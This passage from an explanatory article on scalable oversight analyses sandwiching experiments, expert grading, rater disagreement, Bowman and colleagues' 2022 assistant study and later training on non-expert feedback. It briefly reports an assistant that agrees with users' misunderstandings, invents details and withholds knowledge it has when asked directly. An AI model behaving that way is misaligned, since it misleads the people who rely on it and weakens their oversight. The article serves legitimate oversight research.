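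Clinicians should therefore grade the severity of each error, and researchers should report the severe ones separately. Even then, 200 questions are too few to find rare failures reliably. A model that gives dangerous advice 1% of the time has a 13% chance of giving none in 200 answers. If clinicians find no dangerous answers, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% at the 95% confidence level. An extra set of questions about the riskiest situations, such as overdoses and drug interactions, would find more of these failures for the same amount of expert time. Researchers should exclude these results from R because the extra questions don't represent ordinary ones.

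Researchers should also score the office workers' confidence, because the workers are supposed to know how good their model is. Bowman and colleagues measured calibration error. They grouped answers by how confident people said they were, calculated the share of correct answers in each group, and averaged the differences between confidence and accuracy. In a test with expert evaluators, the clinicians' verdicts would replace the answer key.

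A well-calibrated supervisor may still be unable to tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose clinicians accept 140 of 200 answers. A supervisor who says "70%" about every answer is perfectly calibrated but hasn't separated the good answers from the bad. A second supervisor might say "90%" about 150 answers, of which clinicians accept 135, and "10%" about the other 50, of which they accept 5. This supervisor is equally well calibrated and far more useful. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for accepted, 0 for rejected), distinguishes the two. Lower is better, and the first supervisor scores 0.21 and the second 0.09.

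### Judging blind

Expert evaluators should not know which arm produced an answer, and ideally they should not be the clinicians who trained the expert reference model. In Bowman and colleagues' description, the same experts may both train that model and evaluate the answers. A separate panel reduces bias, because doctors who have spent weeks teaching a model to answer as they would are likely to prefer its answers, even without labels.

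Patwardhan and colleagues ran a careful blind comparison. They gave professionals in the relevant occupation a task, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work, which the professionals ranked with written reasons. For the main results, each model attempted each of 220 tasks three times, and three graders judged each attempt. Removing the labels did not fully hide the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. A reassuring tone might similarly reveal which answers came from an adviser trained by office workers. Researchers can ask the clinicians to guess the source of each answer, and trust the verdicts less if the guesses are better than chance.

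People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score a single answer. But a preference doesn't show whether either answer is safe, and comparing the non-expert and expert arms directly doesn't provide the three numbers in the formula. One solution is to compare every arm with the same set of answers written by doctors. Patwardhan and colleagues used this kind of measure and found that professionals judged 47.6% of the work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, to be at least as good as a human expert's. Three such percentages, one for each arm, could serve as B, N and E.

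Expert verdicts are also noisy, and hidden control items can help measure the noise. METR included 47 human-written code changes that the projects had previously accepted. The maintainers, who didn't know the source, accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a raw score of 34% became 50%. Its error bars omit the uncertainty in the 68% figure, which is about 13 percentage points either way for a sample of 47.

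Some grading errors cancel out in the gap formula. If strict graders reject the same share of acceptable answers in every arm, B, N and E all shrink by the same factor and R stays the same. Random mistakes in both directions don't bias R either, but they make it less certain. If the clinicians in the hypothetical case gave the wrong verdict 15% of the time, the rates would become 43%, 55.6% and 64%. R would still be 0.60, but its interval would widen to 0.20–1.00. Mistakes that favour one arm, for example because graders like its style, do distort R, and more test questions won't remove the distortion.

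### When the experts disagree

Experts often disagree even on simple tasks. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*, note that researchers in an earlier OpenAI summarisation project agreed with one another in only 60% of cases, even less often than in Stiennon and colleagues' project. Stiennon and colleagues reported 95% agreement after discussion, but Hagendorff and Fabi warn that people in groups tend to conform, so the later verdicts weren't necessarily better. They recommend that experts reach a set level of agreement before researchers use their labels as a baseline. It would make sense to record each expert's independent verdict before any discussion.

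Raw agreement can also mislead. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of published papers. Pairs of scientists agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct. But Cohen's kappa, calculated as (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), was only 0.28, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If two people each call about 89% of criticisms correct at random, they will agree about 80% of the time, so there was little room to do better than chance. Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected statistic, was 0.82 on the same judgements. Researchers should publish the raw figure, at least one corrected figure, and how often each verdict occurred.

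A rubric that spells out what graders should look for can help. Hagendorff and Fabi suggest that raters give each summary a single quality rating, based on its accuracy, coverage, condensation and fluency, on a six-point scale with no middle option. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), psychologists and psychiatrists helped define criteria for good replies to users with symptoms of psychosis, and human raters then reached substantial agreement. However, the study left using domain experts as raters to future work, and experts may have firmer opinions.

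*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found poor agreement among three certified psychiatrists who rated 360 AI replies to made-up mental health messages. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes calibrating their ratings together, then independently rated each reply on eight five-point scales without knowing which of four models had written it. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the scales. Anything below 0.40 conventionally counts as poor. Replies about suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed.

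On the scale for how well a reply respected the limits of an AI system, one psychiatrist was consistently stricter than a colleague. The stricter psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 that the colleague gave a 4. Interviews showed that they disagreed because the stricter psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, while the colleague was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and recommended professional help.

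Adding more psychiatrists would make the average more stable. For all scales together, the intraclass correlation was 0.269 for a single rater and 0.525 for the average of three. By the standard formula, eight or nine raters would bring it to about 0.75. But Jafari and colleagues object that such an average may not match any psychiatrist's actual standard. Three raters are too few to show how common each view is in the profession, but their disagreement shows that training and calibration don't guarantee a shared standard.

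Disagreement between psychiatrists can change R, the share of the gap recovered, if they want different things from an answer, but it does no harm if each is equally strict with every arm. For example, two experts might both accept 40% of the baseline's answers and 70% of the reference model's, while the first accepts 65% of the non-expert arm's answers and the second accepts 50%. R is then 0.83 for the first expert and 0.33 for the second. Researchers should calculate R for each expert before pooling their verdicts, because the pooled value of 0.58 describes neither expert.

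### Checking whether graders find the real error

A grader can also reject a bad answer for a bad reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, collected five datasets that make it possible to check for this. They contain long written solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, an artificial language. Experts confirmed that a solution was correct or recorded where or how it went wrong. The researchers then set AI models two tasks: to say whether a solution was flawed, and to identify the flaw. For several of the datasets, they gave human experts the same tasks:

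| Dataset | Material | Flaws the best model identified | Flaws the experts identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | AI-written answers to medical exam questions | 80% | 34% |
| Meta Python650 | Arguments about whether a program is correct | 77% | 60% |
| CELS Law | Sentences from AI-written answers on US law | 82% | 59% |
| CELS Surgery | Sentences from AI-written answers on surgery | 82% | 85% |
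| CELS Lojban | Sentences from AI-written answers on Lojban | 87% | 87% |

The two tasks can give different results. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at recognising flawed solutions, but worse at identifying the flaw. Both models and people did especially badly with faulty arguments that reached the right conclusion. The best model explained the error in 40% of these cases, and the experts did so in 26%.

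In a test of the health adviser, researchers could mix such annotated answers into the clinicians' pile to measure the panel's false positive rate. After training, they could also give the answers to the office workers to see whether the method taught them to find real errors or merely to distrust long answers. The annotations must stay out of the inner loop because they are expert labels.

The datasets have weaknesses. AI models or experts inserted some of the flaws on purpose, and these may look different from errors that arise in training. A Claude model judged whether each description of a flaw matched the experts' description, and it may have favoured certain ways of writing. Agreement among the human annotators also varied between datasets.

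### Is expert supervision an upper bound?

Bowman and colleagues call the experts' evaluation an upper bound on the quality of supervision that people can give the model. The medical results in *FindTheFlaws* are evidence against this, at least for a single expert. The 34% result came from one clinician, whereas several had created the annotations, so Recchia and colleagues think a group might have done better. In surgery, a majority vote of three clinicians slightly outperformed the best model. A reference model trained on the ratings of individual doctors could therefore reproduce many of their errors, and another way of supervising it might work better.

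Experts can still be useful evaluators after a model has outperformed expert practitioners, as long as they can tell good work from bad. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), four audiologists scored consultations on simulated cases without knowing whether an AI system or a human audiologist had conducted them. Each consultation had two raters, and the AI system received higher scores.

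R can therefore exceed 1, but researchers can conclude that the method improves on expert supervision only after ruling out three other explanations. The result may be due to chance, since 75% for the non-experts and 70% for the experts are well within sampling error with 200 questions each. The judges may like the non-expert model's style. The expert arm may also have been poor. In the hypothetical case, if tired clinicians had trained a reference model that reached only 62%, the same office workers' R would have risen from 0.60 to 0.82 without any change in their adviser.

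Mistakes that the whole profession shares are harder to deal with. Suppose most doctors believe an outdated rule about a drug. The clinicians who train the reference model teach it the rule, and the clinicians on the panel accept its answers. If the office workers' adviser gives newer and better advice, the panel marks it wrong and R falls. Blinding and high agreement won't help, since everybody agrees on the mistake. Researchers need evidence that doesn't depend on the panel's opinion, such as clinical trial results or questions whose answers became clear later, but many fuzzy tasks have no such evidence.

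### Knowledge or values?

The comparison assumes that experts and non-experts want the same thing and that the experts know more about how to get it. A commenter on Cotra's 2021 post objected that this assumption fails for moral questions. If most of the non-experts oppose abortion and most of the experts support abortion rights, the non-experts have no obvious reason to train a model that gives the experts' answers. Neither group is making a mistake that better oversight could correct. The commenter was pessimistic about using sandwiching at all for such questions.

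Another commenter replied that such disagreements matter little for the safety of advanced AI, because most human values are so obvious that people rarely think of them as moral questions. For example, nobody wants a machine to flood a room to fill a cauldron. The commenter argued that aligning a system with one randomly chosen person would probably turn out reasonably well and would avoid nearly all of the risk of human extinction. Cotra answered that the important distinction is whether evaluators can tell what is going on, which need not match the distinction between moral and other topics.

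The reply may be right about catastrophes, but the measurement is still flawed because R counts every departure from the experts' preferences as a shortfall. The psychiatrists' dispute over reminders that the user is talking to an AI shows that such preferences affect health advice too. Office workers might want frank odds where clinicians prefer caution, and R would penalize their adviser for being frank.

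Researchers can reduce the problem by having clinicians grade factual accuracy and likely harm separately from tone and emphasis, and by calculating R only for the factual part. After the test, they can also explain the clinicians' reasons to the office workers. Office workers who then change their minds were probably missing information, while those who understand the medical facts and still prefer their own adviser's answer may want something else. Some judgements will be hard to sort this way, because how much risk is acceptable for pain relief depends on both medical facts and what the patient cares about.

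## What did the first experiment with non-expert participants find?

In November 2022, Bowman and colleagues published an experiment in which people chatted with an AI assistant to answer multiple-choice questions. The researchers did not train the model, and they scored the answers against answer keys, without expert evaluators or an expert reference model. They wanted to know whether suitable tasks existed and whether talking to an unreliable model would help people at all.

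### The set-up

The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited ten participants, five for each of two tasks.

The first task used MMLU, a collection of nearly 16,000 exam questions from 57 subjects, including law, medicine and elementary mathematics (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*). The second used QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories and articles. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021, *QuALITY*) hired writers to read the texts and compose the questions. Participants had no time limit on MMLU but had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little to read the whole text.

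Every question had four options, so guessing would get 25% right. Participants first answered 100 questions with the assistant, then a different 100 without it or any other help, such as web search. Any benefit from practice would have raised the unaided scores. On QuALITY, the assistant had the full text from the start. On MMLU, participants had to type in any information about the question that they wanted to give it. For each answer, participants also chose one of five confidence levels. A reset button let them restart the conversation, which removed earlier exchanges from the assistant's input but left them visible on the participant's screen. Surge paid participants at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers.

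Bowman and colleagues also tested the model alone. They first asked it each question directly. In their best method, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times, a second model trained on human preferences picked the best version, and the first model used that version to answer. For MMLU, they added five example questions with correct answers to the prompt.

### Accuracy

The human results cover four of the five participants on each task. The group scores come from a vote among the four, weighted by confidence.

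| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided person (average) | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Unaided group | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model with the best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Assisted person (average) | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Assisted group | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published expert estimate | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With the assistant, the average participant gained 18 percentage points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY, and outscored the model's best method by about 10 points on both. All eight participants got more than 71% right. The group's 12-point gain on MMLU is less certain, because with only 100 questions in each condition, its 95% interval runs from about 0 to 24 points. The interval for the group's 36-point gain on QuALITY runs from about 24 to 48.

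QuALITY was also a better example than MMLU of a model that outperforms its supervisors. When asked directly, the model scored the same on MMLU as the average unaided person. With its best method, which used five expert-labelled examples, it beat individuals but only matched four unaided people voting.

The expert estimates are weaker than they look. For MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues used the 95th-percentile scores of real test-takers where available, such as about 87% on US medical licensing exams, and made educated guesses for the rest. For QuALITY, the "experts" were crowd workers with no time limit. Pang and colleagues took the majority vote of three of these workers on 367 questions, so the fair comparison is with the assisted group's 86.0%, and the remaining gap mostly reflects whether people had time to read the text.

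The MMLU answer key has errors as well. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts recheck 5,700 questions and estimated that 6.49% of the whole collection is faulty. Some questions have a wrong official answer, and others are unclear or have several correct answers, so a specialist would be marked wrong for some correct answers. In virology, the experts found faults in 57% of the questions they checked.

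With the model's best method as the baseline, these figures put the share of the gap recovered by the average assisted person at 40% on MMLU and 37% on QuALITY. But these percentages mean little, because neither expert estimate comes from a version of the assistant that experts had trained.

### Confidence

Participants' average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% without the assistant to 80% with it, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. They went from slightly underconfident to somewhat overconfident, and their calibration error doubled from 6 to 12 points. On QuALITY, confidence rose from 38% to 75%, close to the actual accuracy of 77%, and calibration error fell from 17 to 7 points. Calibration may have improved only on QuALITY because participants could check the assistant's answers against the story, whereas on MMLU they had nothing to check them against.

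The group vote on MMLU was badly overconfident. It reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. About 16 of its 22 wrong answers were at maximum confidence. On QuALITY, 88% of the 89 most confident answers were right.

The voting rule probably contributed to this. It multiplies the probabilities participants give to each option, as if their mistakes were independent. If two people choose the same answer with 80% confidence, and the rule spreads each person's remaining 20% evenly over the other options, the combined confidence is 98%. With three people it is 99.8%. But all four participants had consulted the same assistant, so one false statement could mislead all of them.

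### How participants questioned the assistant

Some of the participants' tactics came from their instructions. The instructions for QuALITY, which Bowman and colleagues adapted slightly for MMLU, recommended asking for quotations and checking that they were real. They also recommended resetting the conversation, because the assistant tended to stick to its mistakes. Participants then worked out which of these ideas were useful and added some of their own.

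On MMLU, participants learned to trust the assistant on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Many asked for definitions and background before they mentioned the answer options. One participant wrote that this "helped me not get primed into believing false answers". Another tactic was to turn each option into a separate true-or-false question, with a reset after each, and look for contradictions. Participants could also get a better answer by correcting a step in the assistant's reasoning, but the assistant sometimes agreed with their misunderstandings.

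In one successful conversation, the participant had to classify a clause in a deed that limited how buyers could divide up farmland. The participant asked the assistant to define a negative covenant, an affirmative covenant and a covenant for quiet enjoyment, then asked which fitted a restriction on lot size. After a reset, the participant gave the assistant the whole case and again got the correct answer, a negative covenant.

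On QuALITY, participants mostly used the assistant to find the relevant passage. Even when it paraphrased, it often mentioned a distinctive term, such as "radium gun", that they could search for in the story. The assistant was less reliable on questions of interpretation, such as what a story's message was, and more often invented details when answering them. The time limit also affected how often participants reset the conversation, which they did 2.0 times per question on MMLU and 0.1 times on QuALITY.

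Resets can expose mistakes that vary from one conversation to the next, but are much less useful against a mistake the model makes every time. In an example from Bowman and colleagues, a participant asked about a 1939 experiment to find out which leadership style had produced the most work. Over three separate conversations, the assistant contradicted itself about which style had produced the least, but it consistently favoured democratic or participative leadership. The participant chose "democratic", and the researchers say the participant accepted a false claim because it sounded confident and plausible.

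### Did the questioning produce the gain?

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts and found a simpler possible explanation for part of the MMLU gain. Participants sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with a correct answer and 5.6 when they ended up with a wrong one. They were most accurate when they sent none. In a replication that Bowman's team ran with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8, according to the longer 2025 version of *Confirmation Bias*. On QuALITY, the relationship was not significant in either dataset.

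Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the MMLU questions they knew and deferred to the assistant on the rest. We can roughly estimate the score this strategy would produce. If people guess at random among the four options whenever they don't know the answer, they need to know about 43% of the answers to score 57.2% unaided. If they give those answers themselves and copy the assistant's direct answers to the other 57% of questions, they will score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%, which is close to the assisted participants' average of 75.4%.

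This match does not prove that participants used the strategy. The calculation makes two generous assumptions, that people always know when they are right and that the assistant does as well on the questions they can't answer as on the rest. The message counts are ambiguous too, since people ask more about harder questions. But the calculation shows that 75% accuracy is no evidence that participants could tell when the assistant was wrong. If they mostly deferred to it, a better model would raise their score without making them better supervisors.

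Bowman's participants also knew more than typical members of the public, or at least tried harder. They scored 57.2% on MMLU without help, while Hendrycks and colleagues had reported 34.5% for workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

Bowman and colleagues also claim that the model is misaligned, in the sense that it has knowledge it fails to use when simply asked. They concede that their tests of the model alone are weak evidence for this, and rely instead on the higher scores of people working with it. But if much of the extra knowledge on MMLU came from the people, those scores don't show that the model had been failing to use its own knowledge.

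### The limitations

Bowman and colleagues give six reasons why their results don't justify using this method to oversee more capable systems. Participants sometimes gave confident answers that were wrong, which rules out the method where mistakes would have serious consequences. Conversation reveals only what a model will produce when asked, and other incentives or examining the model's internal workings might reveal more. The assistant had also effectively received some training on multiple-choice questions. The other three reasons are that participants saw the correct answers, the researchers excluded the two best performers, and the simplified design used unambiguous questions and involved no training.

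Participants saw the correct answer after every question. In the health example, this would be like a clinician marking each of the office workers' judgements as they went along, which the expert exclusion rule forbids. The researchers argue that the questions were too varied for the answers to teach any reusable subject knowledge. Their data fit this argument. Accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions, and only five of the eight participants improved.

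People could still learn from the answers how far to trust the assistant on different kinds of question. They may have learned this within the first few dozen questions, and comparing the two halves would then miss most of the effect. Even so, participants on MMLU remained overconfident despite a correction after every question.

The two participants excluded from the results scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY without help. Each did better than the assisted group's vote on the same task, though on a different set of questions. The researchers could not fully rule out cheating, but thought one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

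Excluding them makes the average benefit look larger. With them included, average unaided accuracy would have been about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY. The published results don't include their assisted scores, but if the assistant had made no difference to their accuracy, the average gain would have been 15 points instead of 18 on MMLU and 23 instead of 28 on QuALITY.

The exclusion hides what happens when a person knows more than the model. Such a person might ignore the assistant, benefit from it a little, or give up correct answers because of it. The researchers had good reason to remove people who did not fit the design, but they chose whom to remove using scores from the experiment itself. It would be cleaner to set a cut-off and screen people on separate questions before the experiment begins.

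Nobody trained the assistant during the experiment, so at the end it would still have answered about 57% of MMLU questions correctly when asked directly.

If developers had then trained the assistant on the participants' answers, the training data would have contained many errors, because about a quarter of an assisted individual's MMLU answers were wrong. Keeping only the group's 84 most confident answers would not have removed most of the errors, because about 16 of those answers were also wrong.

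### What the experiment established

The participants used the model to produce better answers of their own, but those answers still fell short of the expert estimates. Because the participants never changed the model, the experiment was not a case of weak supervisors aligning a stronger model, although people sometimes describe it that way.

The experiment showed that a 2022 model could help people with some tasks they did poorly by themselves, most clearly reading under a time limit. It also showed that ordinary conversation with an unreliable assistant could raise people's accuracy well above both what they achieved alone and what the model achieved. Bowman and colleagues were similarly modest in their conclusion, calling the results an encouraging sign that scalable oversight would be "tractable to study with present models". The experiment did not test whether non-experts can train a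 reliable model.

The MMLU half of the experiment would no longer work with a leading model. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the best systems now match or exceed the human baseline on MMLU, so their ability no longer lies between that of non-experts and experts. To repeat this half, researchers would need a weaker model or harder questions.

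## How close has training on non-expert feedback come to training with expert feedback?

Unlike Bowman's 2022 experiment, some studies have trained a model on feedback from people who could not fully judge its work, or from models simulating such people. Each study lacks part of the comparison described earlier, usually the expert reference model, so together they give only indirect evidence of how much of the gap non-experts can close.

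### Summaries of whole books

One of the oldest studies is still among the nearest to the full procedure. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 models to summarise novels. A labeller needed more than 12 hours on average to read a whole book, so judging even one summary properly was expensive. The OpenAI team therefore divided the work in a way that let labellers supervise it without having read the book:

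1. A program cuts the book into about 200 passages of some 600 tokens (roughly 450 words) each, and the model summarises every passage.
2. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries together, and the model summarises the result.
3. The process repeats, usually twice more, until one summary covers the whole book.

Labellers wrote example summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's summaries in repeated rounds of RLHF. They judged each summary only against the text it summarised. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of earlier summaries, mostly written by the model.

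The final evaluation used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training text. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80% of the time on which model summaries were better. Just over 5% of the summaries from the best model, which had 175 billion parameters, received a 6, and just over 15% received a 5. The labellers' own summaries sometimes got the same scores but were much better on average. The model trained on comparisons clearly outperformed one of the same size that only imitated the labellers' examples.

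This study comes close to the full procedure because people with a partial view gave repeated feedback, the feedback changed the model, and better-informed people then judged the result. It also includes a choice that partly resembles the decision to stop. The last version of the largest model, which had trained on the most feedback, was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues had already detected the decline from ratings of the partial summaries, and they committed to the earlier version before the whole-book evaluation began. So on this task, people could notice that training had gone wrong without seeing the whole book.

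But the labellers lacked time rather than knowledge, and the evaluators came from the same pool. The researchers also trained the labellers, arranged detailed feedback on their work, and decided when the model was good enough to move on to longer passages.

Nobody trained a reference model on expert feedback, because the experts would have had to read every book. Labellers could have covered at most 2,000 whole books with the labour needed to produce 100,000 examples and comparisons of partial summaries. The human-written summaries show how far the model fell short of human work, but not how much of the gap came from weak supervision. GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, so better-informed labellers might not have raised its scores much.

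Some errors seem to come from labellers seeing only part of the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks the main character for their hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that this means a dance. The model saw only the passage and described it as a marriage proposal. A labeller with only that passage could easily have made the same mistake, and labellers at the next level up would have read about the proposal as if it were part of the plot.

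### Training a model to ask better questions

Zhou and colleagues built a system that turns a short request for a website into a requirements document. They divided up the user's decisions instead of the material. They present the work as a sandwiching experiment, and its training stage is closer to an inner loop than Bowman's experiment was, although no person took part in that stage.

The system works through a tree of small choices, and the user can also answer "don't know" or "don't care". A model called the interaction agent asks the questions and summarizes the answers on each topic in a short note, which the system uses to revise the rest of the tree. At the end, another model writes the document from the notes.

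In one example, a user wants a Spanish-language news site for readers in Peru and the rest of Latin America. The agent describes three types of reader, and the user ranks professionals first. It then offers four editorial strategies, and the user chooses data-driven journalism. The agent records this as the site's "core focus", and the system removes the market analysis branch. But in the target document, data journalism is only one of four main functions, alongside topic channels, live video and fact-checking. The user can still bring up the others later, but two quick choices have already had a large effect on the plan. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the risk that accumulated preferences will amplify an early misunderstanding.

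#### The two rewards

Zhou and colleagues trained only the interaction agent, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters that they had first fine-tuned on 700 examples. They did not train Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the documents, or OpenAI's o4-mini, which revised the tree. The training could therefore improve the questions the user received, but not the stronger model that used the answers.

The user reward is a penalty for irrelevant questions:

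UR = −(number of "don't care" answers) / (number of answers)

If the user answers "don't care" to 3 of 12 questions on a topic, the reward is −0.25. A "don't know" doesn't lower it. The user doesn't have to judge a finished document, which helps when they couldn't do so reliably. But the agent gets no extra reward for discovering a requirement the user forgot to mention, and it can keep its score high by asking only about obvious features.

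The second version of the training added two rewards from an evaluator that could see the target document. The outcome reward (OR) is the share of the target's requirements that appear in the finished document. The progress reward (PR) is 1 if the latest note improves coverage of the target and 0 if it doesn't. For an interview with n topics, the total is:

R = (1/n) × Σ(PR + UR) + 0.5 × OR

Suppose an interview covers four topics. The progress rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 1, the user rewards are −0.25, 0, −0.5 and −0.25, and the finished document contains 60% of the requirements. The topic rewards add up to 2, for an average of 0.5. The outcome adds 0.3, bringing the total to 0.8.

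#### What the training achieved

Training covered only the first two of the document's five modules, the product overview and the core functions. Zhou and colleagues then tested the agent on all five, first with the same supporting models as in training and then with GPT-5 in both supporting roles. Each score is the share of target requirements that the documents satisfied. The two middle columns are simple averages of the published module scores.

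| Supporting models | Training of the agent | Trained modules | Untrained modules | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 0.580 | 0.500 | 0.527 |
| | User reward | 0.609 | 0.487 | 0.536 |
| | User and evaluator rewards | 0.620 | 0.518 | 0.559 |
| GPT-5 | Before reinforcement learning | 0.632 | 0.606 | 0.616 |
| | User reward | 0.653 | 0.614 | 0.629 |
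| | User and evaluator rewards | 0.687 | 0.640 | 0.659 |

With the original supporting models, the user reward alone raised the average by 0.009 and the combined rewards raised it by 0.032, so the user reward achieved about 28% of the combined gain. With GPT-5, the gains were 0.013 and 0.043, so the share was about 30%.

The first of these percentages is sensitive to the starting average. Zhou and colleagues also report that average as 0.532, the figure that matches their five module scores. With 0.532 as the baseline, the user reward's share falls from 28% to 15%. The gains are so small that a difference of half a percentage point in one score can halve the result, and the published averages have no error bars.

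The average also combines different results for trained and untrained modules. On the trained modules, the user reward achieved about 73% of the combined gain with the original supporting models and 39% with GPT-5. With the original models, it made results on the untrained modules slightly worse. Coverage fell from 0.539 to 0.522 for non-functional requirements, such as speed and reliability, and from 0.524 to 0.496 for business rules, while it rose from 0.436 to 0.443 for user experience design. Zhou and colleagues write that both versions of the training improved the untrained modules, but the user reward improved them only with GPT-5.

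The evaluator's rewards did not help consistently either. When Zhou and colleagues added the outcome reward but left out the progress reward, the agent averaged 0.532 with the original supporting models, no better than before reinforcement learning. With GPT-5, the same agent scored 0.655, nearly as high as with all three rewards.

#### Why 28% or 30% is not the share of the gap recovered

The upper standard for these percentages is an agent trained on both rewards rather than an expert reference model, so they are not strictly the share of the gap recovered. The experiment had no arm with expert supervision alone. A language model that could see the target document played the expert, and its outcome reward used the same kind of score as the final test. The agent trained on both rewards therefore had the advantage of practising on the test's measure, although not necessarily on the same cases.

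The user reward also contained more information than a real non-expert could provide. All the feedback in training came from simulated users who could see the target document and were instructed to answer "don't care" whenever a question went beyond it. The agent could learn from each such answer that it had strayed from the target, so the supposedly weak signal came partly from the target document itself. Real people's indifference is a less reliable guide, since someone may not care about backups until they lose their data.

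The evaluator may also have influenced the decision to stop training. Zhou and colleagues tested the best-performing version of each trained agent. If they used the evaluator's scores to pick that version, the users' feedback alone did not determine which versions they compared.

The study's only human supervisor was a hired non-expert who worked through ten cases with GPT-5. Coverage rose as this person answered more questions, and they reported having detailed control. But the test had no comparison group, so it can't show that the tree worked better than an ordinary conversation. The model was also static during the test, and the study didn't train the agent on any human feedback.

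Zhou and colleagues' headline result, a 54% improvement, comes from tests with simulated users done before the training. In those tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied 55.4% of the requirements with the tree and 35.9% after free-form conversation. Free-form conversation is a weak baseline, because Gemini CLI, a Google coding tool that wrote its document from the short request without asking any questions, satisfied 46.4%. The tree's relative gain over Gemini CLI was about 19%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tree gained 9% over free-form conversation and less than 4% over Claude Code, a similar tool from Anthropic.

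Some of the overall scores are also hard to reconcile with the module scores. Gemini's five module scores average 40.3% with free-form conversation and 52.8% with the tree, a relative gain of 31%. For GPT-5, averaging the modules gives a gain of 18%, compared with the reported 33%. The overall score counts individual requirements, so it needn't equal the module average exactly, but these differences are large. The tree still scores higher for all three models on either calculation.

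### Letting in a little expertise

Bowman's design uses no experts in the inner loop. Two other methods use a small amount of expert help and try to get more out of it. Neither can show that non-experts would succeed alone, but both are relevant in practice because developers today can usually afford some expert time.

#### Specialists who can only rule things out

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses specialists' negative judgements to evaluate a model on questions that no single specialist can answer. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can be confident that it isn't the heart. Each question has K possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. For every question, the researchers pick one specialist at random and ask whether the answer lies in that person's field. A "yes" identifies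 the correct answer, while a "no" rules out only one option.

The negative answers alone are enough to estimate the model's accuracy. Suppose there are four options and the model avoids the ruled-out option on 90% of questions, so that it picks that option on 10%. A wrong answer has a one in three chance of being the option that the specialist happened to rule out. The model must therefore be wrong about three times as often as it is caught, or on 30% of questions, so its accuracy is 70%. If q is the share of questions on which it avoids the ruled-out option, the general formula is:

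accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

These weaker labels are less informative, so researchers need 1 + (K − 2)/A negative labels to match the precision of one full label, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy. This is about four for a model that gets 70% right with four options, and 71 for one that gets 20% right with 16 options. Yin and colleagues found that estimates from negative labels alone were very imprecise on a set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries. Combining them with some full labels worked better.

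The formula assumes that the specialists make no mistakes in their own fields. Suppose there are four options and each specialist wrongly says "no" to 10% of the cases that belong to them. A model that is truly 70% accurate would appear to be about 64% accurate, because the specialists would rule out some of its right answers.

Yin and colleagues also used the estimate to improve an AI system, though without training the model's weights. Automated search programs tried different workflows, which are arrangements of prompts and model calls, and used the estimated accuracy to choose between them. The resulting workflows outperformed several designed by hand on science questions, mathematics questions and medical abstracts. However, the researchers produced all the "specialist" labels from existing answer keys, so no cardiologist or financial analyst took part. They also tried two versions of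 the score in each search and reported whichever did better. The experiment shows that a search can use negative labels when those labels are always right, but it doesn't show how well real specialists would provide them.

#### Tracing the harm done by a bad rating

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, use a small set of expert comparisons to find the bad ratings in a large set from non-experts. An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. For a reward model, the influence of a comparison d on the expert set is:

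influence(d) = −g_expert · H⁻¹ · g_d

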